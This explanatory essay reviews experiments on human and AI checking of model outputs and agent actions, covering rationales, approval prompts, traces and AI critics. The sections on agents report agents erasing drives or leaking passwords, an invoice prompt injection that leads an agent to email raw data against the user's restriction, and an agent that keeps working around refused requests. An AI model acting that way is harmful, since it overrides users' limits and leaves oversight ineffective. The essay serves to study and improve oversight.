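The derivation needs only the share of wrong answers, *e* = 0.3. A judgment is accurate if the person rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one, and the person accepts either a wrong answer or a right one. So:

accuracy = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · (1 − *f*)

acceptance = *e* · (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) · (1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *f* and leaves *e* · (2*d* − 1), which gives:

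*d* = ½ · [(accuracy − acceptance) / *e* + 1]

In the rationale group, accuracy is 5.7 percentage points below acceptance. Dividing −0.057 by 0.3 gives −0.19, so *d* is 0.81 / 2, or about 41%. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on wrong answers alone, and the rationale group did significantly worse than the other two.

Most of this does not show in overall accuracy. The three figures are within five points of each other and do not differ significantly, because the rationale group accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for many of the wrong ones it missed. People's confidence in their judgments was also about the same in every group, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of five.

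The rationale group caught about as many errors per hour as the group with the full article, but only because it checked more answers. In 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, people with rationales would miss about 180 errors, compared with 79 for people with the article and 58 for people with passages. For anyone who has to review the whole table, the number of missed errors matters much more than the number caught per hour.

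The times may be misleading because they cover only accurate judgments. In the rationale group, about 85% of accurate judgments were acceptances of right answers, compared with less than three quarters in the other two groups, and accepting may be quicker than rejecting. Even if every inaccurate judgment took twice as long as an accurate one, passages would still be well ahead, with about 23 catches per hour compared with 15 for the article and 14 for rationales.

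It is less clear that passages made people better at recognising errors. Sensitivity, calculated from the two derived rates, is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with rationales. The criterion varies far more, at 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively, which means that people with passages were stricter than people with the article, and people with rationales were much more lenient. Some of the extra errors caught with passages therefore came from rejecting more answers overall, both right and wrong. Passages did make review more efficient, because they cut the time per judgment by 28% with little or no loss of sensitivity.

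Where errors are rare, that strictness would mean rejecting more right answers for each wrong one caught. If 5% of answers were wrong and the rates stayed the same, people with passages would reject about 150 right answers per 1,000 to catch 40 wrong ones. People with the article would reject about 87 to catch 37. The extra rejections may be acceptable in document checking, where a false rejection often leads only to a second look at the source.

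I would not count on stricter reviewing to make rationales work. Sensitivity hardly falls with rationales, but that result is fragile because the rationale group rejected very few right answers. If the true rate of such rejections were 4% instead of 2%, sensitivity would be about 1.5. It is also hard to see how these reviewers could have been stricter in a useful way, given what they had on the screen.

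### Was the test fair to rationales?

The prompt asked the model to defend every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those rationales in the study. They don't report how many there were, though the number could change what the result means. If the model objected to six of the 15 wrong answers, people who accepted every rationale would have caught about 40% of the errors, which is how many the group shown rationales caught. It is possible that hardly anyone in that group found an error independently.

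Participants were also told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the same model generated both the answers and the rationales, and it was told to justify the answers, not check them. People have good reason to accept an answer they believe a second system has checked, so this description may partly explain the low detection rate. A real check might have helped, since GPT-OSS:20B had the article in its prompt and would probably have caught the error of placing Scotland in Canada.

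Finally, the verification argument applies fairly directly here, because people with rationales had no source to compare them with. They could look for contradictions in the text or use what they already knew about grouse. The passage group could not open the article either, but they had some of its words.

Irons and colleagues prefer a slightly different explanation, from research on automation in general. Machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice mistakes. Both explanations fit the results, because the passages were source text without a verdict and the rationales were generated text that usually came with one. An experiment could distinguish between them by giving people passages with a verdict, or a generated summary without one.

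Other parts of the design probably helped all three groups. The researchers dropped a participant's judgments on any article where the participant barely opened the aid or finished the five answers in under 30 seconds, and they replaced anyone who did this on two or more articles. Employers can't replace the judgments of reviewers who skip the evidence. But the participants had no stake in the quality of the data, and Irons and colleagues think professional data curators might accept fewer bad rationales.

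The rationales also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although the share of wrong answers was the same for everyone. People with rationales rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of seven, while the other two groups gave 4.1 and 4.3. All three groups trusted their aid about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers concluded that the AI must be accurate, and that this could make them check less.

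### Locations and lists

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split the fields into simple ones (location and technology) and synthesized ones (threats, main finding and recommended actions). A simple answer is a single fact, while a synthesized answer is a list or summary that can draw on several parts of the article.

For simple answers, accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. For synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with rationales. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People with rationales accepted more synthesized answers than people with the article did, and people with passages accepted fewer.

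A single sentence can confirm that a study took place in Scotland, but confirming a list of three threats can take passages from three different parts of the article, and one of the threats might not be in the article at all. One planted error listed feeding stations, restrictions on hunting permits for predators, and a public education campaign as recommendations. The article did recommend feeding the predators, so a paragraph about feeding would support part of the answer and could make the rest look plausible. A careful reader who sees only three passages can't tell whether the missing support is elsewhere in the article, and Irons and colleagues think people in this position may have preferred to reject the answer.

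This suggests that software that fills in tables from documents should show passages for single facts and open the document itself for summaries and lists. The evidence is thin, since there were only six simple and nine synthesized fields across three articles, and Irons and colleagues had not planned the comparison between the two types as a main test. Document length would also matter. These were short news articles that people could read once and use for five answers. With a 60-page contract, reading everything would take far longer, and three paragraphs would probably leave out more.

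### Search results, rationales and arguments for both sides

An older experiment had already found that rationales save time and hide errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. The rationales came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. That model is now very out of date, but the findings about the participants' behaviour may be less dated.

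The 200 claims, half of them true, came from a collection that people had written based on Wikipedia to fool other people. Five groups of 16 people took part, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claim. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program that compares meanings as well as words. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and rationale, based on the same ten paragraphs, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the rationale. The last group got two-sided explanations, in which ChatGPT argued separately that the claim was true and that it was false.

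ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right, including for the groups that did not see the verdict.

| What participants saw | Minutes per claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| Rationale | 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
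| Passages and rationale | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | – | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's rationales. They would have been right 78% of the time if they had accepted every ChatGPT verdict. Rationales gave about the same accuracy as passages in well under half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its rationales did worse than people who saw only the claim, and worse than chance.

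Here rationales come out ahead on catches per hour. A person with rationales gets through about 59 claims an hour, of which ChatGPT has 13 wrong, and corrects between four and five of those. A person with passages gets through 24, of which five are wrong, and ends up right on about three. The likeliest reason for the difference from the CSIRO experiment is the amount of text. The ten paragraphs had 188 words each on average, or almost 1,900 per claim, while Irons and colleagues showed only three paragraphs. Passages are a fast way to check only if there are few of them. (Rationales still let through more errors per 1,000 claims, about 143 compared with 101.)

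Showing people both the passages and the rationale did not work very well, even though they could check one against the other. They took longer than with passages alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy with either aid alone. Sixteen people saw only about 70 wrong verdicts between them, so a moderate benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed.

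The two aids also tended to fail on the same claims. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the sentences needed to judge the claim. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the rest, and people were also less accurate on them. A reviewer can catch a misreading by comparing a rationale with the passages it came from, but that comparison won't reveal evidence the search missed.

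Two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy works out at about 69%, lower than with the ordinary rationale. Whether ChatGPT was right or wrong, people with two-sided explanations did no better than people with passages.

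People who read both arguments most often based their decisions on which one was more convincing. This works only some of the time. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim, a mistake that is easy to spot. But another, false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. ChatGPT just repeated that rank when arguing for the claim, and wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Readers couldn't tell from the two arguments which rank was right, although they could find out in seconds from a table of managers.

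In 2023, when people with ordinary rationales correctly overruled ChatGPT, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that the rationale contradicted itself. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so I expect people to catch a smaller share of their errors unless they have something other than the rationale to look at. The total number of missed errors might still fall, because newer models are also wrong less often.

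### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), reports more encouraging results for rationales, probably because every participant could open the evidence. In the experiment, 208 participants from Prolific each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

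One group saw no further explanation. Another saw a verdict explanation, which used quotations from the documents to show why the model labeled the claim true or false. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the explanation was that the original quotation concerned only badly placed windmills. The third group saw an uncertainty explanation, which listed phrases in the claim and the documents that agreed or conflicted, and how each one affected the model's certainty.

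Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Counting the second choice as a rejection gives these rates:

| Explanation | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 27% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 61% | 24% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 68% | 29% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Sensitivity comes to about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance, but some participants found them confusing. In the windmill explanation, one of the phrases given as evidence was only the two words "expended to".

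In the last column, people with explanations opened fewer documents and judged about as well as people without them, so the explanations may have replaced some reading without making judgments worse. It is unclear whether this saved time, because the main results include no comparison of review times and reading the explanations also takes time. The result also depends on only four wrong verdicts.

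Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people assess the AI critically whichever explanation they saw. That is plausible, since people named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Access to evidence also can't explain why rationales did so much more harm in Si's experiment, where one group had the passages too. Si's participants had ten paragraphs rather than two documents, and the explanations in the newer study quoted specific parts of each document, which makes checking easier. The choices also differed, and "do more research" is an easier way to express doubt than declaring a claim false.

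The researchers had to redesign the task to get this result. In early trial sessions, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a limit of five minutes per claim. In a real fact-checking office, ignoring the AI might be the right choice, because the verdict doesn't add much if the two relevant documents are already on the screen and short enough to read.

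Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment as a chapter. The chapter describes the same 208 people, so it is not a second result.

Putting the evidence on the page probably made people more likely to look at it. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time.

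### Finer links and staged inspection

Some designers have tried to link answers to sources more precisely. PaperTrail, a system for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers, breaks both the answer and the papers into single claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that no paper supports, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The second kind of mark is unusual, and it is useful because a reader can't find omissions by checking the claims in the answer.

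Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the *PaperTrail* system with 26 researchers, who edited text from a language model once with the system and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit the text any more than before. Many found the screen cluttered, and time was short. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the generated text to avoid a tiring task, despite being more suspicious of it.

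The study measured editing as the number of characters people added, deleted or replaced, relative to the length of the text. This is a poor measure of errors caught, since correcting "third" to "fifth" takes far fewer keystrokes than rewriting a clumsy sentence. So the participants could have corrected more errors without editing measurably more. Still, there is no sign that lower trust led to better checking.

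VArify avoids clutter by showing the evidence in stages. It uses FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers, to answer questions about food and health. Before the answer appears, the user sees a short summary of the retrieved evidence and has to tick a box confirming they have reviewed it. A diagram groups the evidence into broad categories, and the user can open a category to see individual links and then the sentence in the original paper. If the search went wrong, the user can correct it and run it again.

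Lee, Lam and colleagues (*VArify*, 2026) chose this design after watching five students use a simpler version. The students mostly read the answer first and then searched the evidence for something that matched it. One student stopped checking whenever an answer agreed with what they expected.

Six food scientists then tried the finished system. One noticed an odd link listing blueberries as a source of curcumin, the yellow pigment in turmeric. In the original paper, researchers had injected the curcumin into the blueberries. When a question about heart disease produced very little evidence, the same scientist found that the search had used the narrower term "pulmonary heart disease". A rationale based on the retrieved evidence would not have helped with either error, because the evidence was wrong or incomplete.

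These finds depended on what the scientist already knew. Someone who didn't know what blueberries contain would have had no reason to open that link. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not warn users about relevant facts that are missing from the search results and unknown to the user.

The effect on effort is not settled, because the study had no comparison group and did not measure time or count errors. Lee and colleagues say that the extra things to inspect might reduce the work of checking or only move it around. Two of the six scientists sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one found the delay confusing. Staging saves time if people can stop early on most answers and still look further into the bad ones, so the first stage has to show which answers are bad. In VArify, the first stage is a summary written by a language model, and the summary can leave out the same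 things as the answer.

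## Approving the actions of software agents

The reviewers in those experiments judged text, but a software agent also takes actions such as sending messages, buying tickets, changing files or running programs. Its reviewer is usually the person who gave it the task. Because agents can be slow, this person often does something else while waiting, then has to work out what the agent did or quickly decide whether to allow its next action.

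### What an agent shows its user

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent can use a web browser, run code and edit files. Its screen has most of the elements that current agents show their users:

- a plan, which the user can edit before the agent starts
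- a description of each action and the agent's stated reason for it
- short summaries of groups of actions
- a live view of the agent's browser, and screenshots that the system saves at regular intervals
- a final answer with a summary
- approval prompts, which pause the agent before an action it can't reverse

The trace includes everything except the approval prompts. Its screenshots are copies of what the browser displayed, but a language model generates its descriptions, reasons and summaries, which can be wrong. One participant ordering a pizza and side dishes read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

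Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work on the programmer's own computer and can access most of what the programmer can. Before certain actions, the program that runs the agent displays a command and asks for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission request contained a dense piece of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. Short commands can reveal even less, because approving a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains.

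### Approval fatigue

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent erasing a drive or leaking passwords. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels.

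Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking for approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the agent asked for approval, but its prompt didn't make clear enough what the command would do. These figures add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

These numbers don't measure how often approval prompts work, because people rarely post a report when a prompt saves their files. User review was seldom the only cause. The model's mistakes were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and gaps in the protections around it were in 218.

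Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. It fits the account from the maze studies, in which people check only when it seems worth the effort. Most requests are harmless, and a long command takes time to work through, after which the reviewer may still not know what it will do. An error could wipe a whole drive, but people still won't check if they think the chance of one is close to zero.

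For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 48% believed they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. The true figures for carelessness are probably higher, since people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

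In the survey, 77% of practitioners checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 56% would never grant an agent administrator access. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them catch a harmful action that looks ordinary. Reviewers also don't always know whether an agent has complied with a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which later stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach involved anything they had refused.

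Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, though most of those requests may well have been harmless. In a more worrying study they describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than having them approve each one. When people could set rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them later.

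Some developers look at the trace instead of individual requests, but few look at it closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, in July and August 2025. The developers put effort into oversight before the agent started: they listed forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and divided work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the trace. Several assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the agent's actions.

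Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was reasonable for small tasks, because the agents finished quickly and the developers could review the code afterwards. That is less reassuring for long tasks, or for an agent that sends emails, where there may be nothing to review until it is too late.

### Errors in an aquarium bill

In the first of three studies of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once. One in nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

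In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but they still didn't get the right answer. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One knew because the agent had asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant part of a page.

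Errors like these are hard to find in a list of actions. An estimated price can look like any other price, and the list has no entry for the part of a page the agent never opened. Participants also ignored some problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

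- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each display. They always had access to the full trace and could reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

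| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

People who missed an error often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed which steps the agent had taken but not whether it had done them correctly. For example, an agent can sensibly search the staff directory but copy the wrong name from it. Participants liked the assumptions in the specification, and one praised it for showing what the agent had failed to find.

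Participants caught 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification, 12 with the citation display and 9 with the flowchart. This ranking is uncertain because each display was tested on its own three tasks, and the specification may have had easier errors. Participants also took about a third longer with the specification than with the other two displays, partly because they consulted the full trace more often. The citation display was therefore slightly ahead in errors caught per hour, at 3.2 compared with 2.9 for the specification and 2.4 for the flowchart.

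### The final interface and Hedges' *g*

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

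| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds, all answers | 232.9 | 221.3 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Seconds, when participants caught an error | 270.8 | 229.6 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence out of seven, when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

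Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread of the measurements. This puts effects on seconds and effects on a seven-point scale into the same units. For two separate sets of measurements:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*g* = *d* · [1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)]

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation within the two sets combined, and *N* is the total number of measurements. The bracket corrects for the fact that *d* tends to come out too large in small samples. (For outcomes covering all answers, the researchers used a version that allows for each person having tried both interfaces.)

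People who caught an error did so an average of 41.2 seconds faster with the new interface than with the old one. The standard deviation was 61.7 seconds, so *d* is −0.67. Because there were only 26 of these judgments, *d* is multiplied by 0.97 to correct for the small sample, which gives a *g* of −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign. If the times follow bell curves, a randomly chosen time with the new interface would be shorter than a randomly chosen time with the old one in about 68% of pairs.

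The interval for this result includes zero, so the time saving could be due to chance. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats the 26 judgments as independent although they came from only 12 people. Estimating *g* to within 0.2 either way would take about 190 caught errors with each interface. A study of this size can reveal problems with a design and detect very large effects, but it can't establish a moderate time saving or rule out a moderate change in accuracy.

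Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, according to a reconstruction from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old one. So there is no sign that the new interface helped people catch more errors, although with so few judgments it could have raised or lowered the detection rate by more than 25 percentage points.

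The new interface may also make reviewers' confidence less useful for finding mistakes. With the old interface, participants' average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. A company could have used that difference to send doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 judgments with each interface, but a company would want to check for this effect before adopting such a display.

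The green ticks may be one reason, because they were based on the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed reviewers a tick.

### A harmless-looking email to an auditor

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval prompt that does not depend on the agent's account of its work. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. After reading it, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks permission to send the file to the auditor.

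The user can see the problem with this request only by connecting three facts from different times: the original restriction, the source of the file's contents and the proposed email. On its own, the request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

The researchers' software makes this connection in several steps. First, a recorder outside the agent's control logs each action, the files involved and the result. Second, the software keeps a family tree of files. Whenever the agent reads some files and writes a new one, the new file inherits all their ancestors:

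ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

If the agent had first saved the rows in a temporary file and made report.csv from that, report.csv would still descend from the raw invoices. The rule cautiously counts every file the agent read as a possible source. A legitimate file of totals would also descend from the raw invoices, so the software has to check how the agent made the file as well as where the data came from.

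Third, the software works out the combined effect of the proposed action and compares it with the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown". An automatic gate can use this result to block the action. A human reviewer sees only a statement of the effect. In this case, it says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending the email would pass it to the auditor. It appears below the user's original words and directly above the decision buttons, and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind it.

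### More information or better organisation?

Hossain and colleagues tested this display with 80 volunteers. Each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests were unsafe. Twenty people used each of four displays:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- the same prompt with details such as the exact file and recipient
- a log, which added the user's original instruction and every recorded event in order of time
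- the consequence display, which contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and combined them in one statement

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the approval rates.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
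| Action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the conventional prompt. The first 22.5 points of that drop came from giving people more information. The 22.5-point drop is probably too large to be chance, but the extra information more than doubled the median decision time. The drop may also overstate the benefit in practice, because the two simpler displays left out the user's restriction, and a real user would have written that restriction and would probably remember at least part of it.

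Only the comparison between the log and the consequence display tests the effect of how the facts were organised, since both contained the same facts. Unsafe approvals fell by a further 8.3 points with the consequence display, or 7.9 after adjusting for factors such as the type of task. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so better organisation may have helped a lot, a little or not at all. The evidence that the display saved time is slightly stronger. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with it, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

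This fits the maze studies, where the same information helped more in a form that was easier to check. But better organisation did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display, perhaps because a single sentence compresses such a chain too much.

People also approved slightly fewer safe requests as the displays became more detailed. Their calculated sensitivity rose, so they got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they also became stricter. The added strictness matters when unsafe requests are rare. If 1% of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, users of the consequence display would stop about three more unsafe actions than users of the conventional prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more safe requests and take almost five more hours.

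The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and people reviewing their own work might be more careful or more tired. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study, meaning that they did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data. Without a published plan, researchers can more easily choose the analysis that looks best, even unintentionally, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory. They presented the consequence statements as correct, so the study can't show how people would react to a wrong one.

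### Asking people less often

Even with better prompts, users can have too many to review. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take almost two hours, and most users would probably stop reading long before the end.

One alternative is to let software block the clear cases. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents on tasks that contained attacks. The agents carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the automatic gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. The gate also stopped each agent from finishing four of the 120 legitimate tasks. It recognised violations much less reliably when parts of the record were missing, and a violation it doesn't recognise won't appear in a consequence statement either. The researchers suggest that people review the cases the software marks as unknown.

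Another option is to let the agent act first and ask the user to approve the results. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and doesn't have to predict this from a command. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can take back a leaked password. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect their own changes noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the user would have to spot the damage when reviewing them.

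Companies can also ask a second language model to review the first one's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how traces affect such AI overseers. Five models judged whether restaurant recommendations met a user's requirements, for example a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseers always had the evidence they needed to identify a wrong recommendation, such as a review complaining about an $80 meal for two.

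The researchers changed the trace but kept the recommendations and evidence the same. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a four-step summary or a detailed account of checking every requirement. The most elaborate version added a statement that the recommending model had verified one particular requirement. When a recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it failed.

Across 4,551 judgments, the five overseer models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations with every kind of trace. But more elaborate traces made some of them reject more correct recommendations too. In the most strongly affected model, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. Averaged over all five models, each step towards a more elaborate trace raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%. Three such steps would triple the odds, turning a false rejection rate of 10%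 into about 25%.

In signal detection terms, the traces moved the overseers' threshold for rejecting a recommendation without making them worse at recognising errors. The threshold moved partly because some reviews had no label naming the restaurant, so the overseers couldn't match the evidence to the recommendation. Adding labels greatly reduced the false rejections but did not eliminate them. The effect was mostly confined to three models that anyone can download, and two Claude models from Anthropic barely changed. Because the errors were easy to detect, the experiment can't show whether a persuasive trace would hide a subtler error.

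Chen and colleagues did not test people, and the participants who used Magentic-UI's flowchart seem to have done the opposite, treating a reasonable process as a reason to accept the result. The overseers' false rejections could still create work for human reviewers. If 5% of 1,000 outputs were wrong and a person had to check everything the overseer rejected, raising the false rejection rate from 10% to 25% would give that person about 140 more correct outputs to check.

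## Reviewing code and long answers with the help of AI critics

A person reviewing a long program or an answer about surgery may miss errors even with plenty of time. Showing the reviewer a critique from a second model can help, because confirming or dismissing a suspected error is usually easier than finding one.

A critique can work like Fok and Weld's certificates, but only to show that an output is wrong. If it names an input that crashes a program, the reviewer can check the claim in seconds by running the program with that input. If it lists no problems, the output may still be wrong, because the critic may have missed something.

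### Hidden flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe an early AI critic from OpenAI. They collected thousands of examples in which people summarised one aspect of a text, pointed out a fault in a summary or judged whether a critique was helpful, and trained a language model to imitate them. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

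The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had hidden on purpose, and people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. People took about as long with critiques as without, apart from the time spent recording extra faults.

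People with help also raised more false alarms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the listed faults valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. Because people with help listed more faults, this works out to about 0.39 invalid faults per summary with help and 0.23 without, and 0.96 valid faults with help and 0.62 without. Most of the additional faults were minor.

### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

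Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code only checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so files in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and suggested a safer check.

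OpenAI trained the critic in several steps:

1. A contractor took code from ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug and explained it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compared three machine-generated critiques with their own explanation. They rated each for thoroughness, for whether it mentioned the planted bug, for invented or trivial faults, and overall.
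4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
5. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to train the critic to produce critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less about which was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

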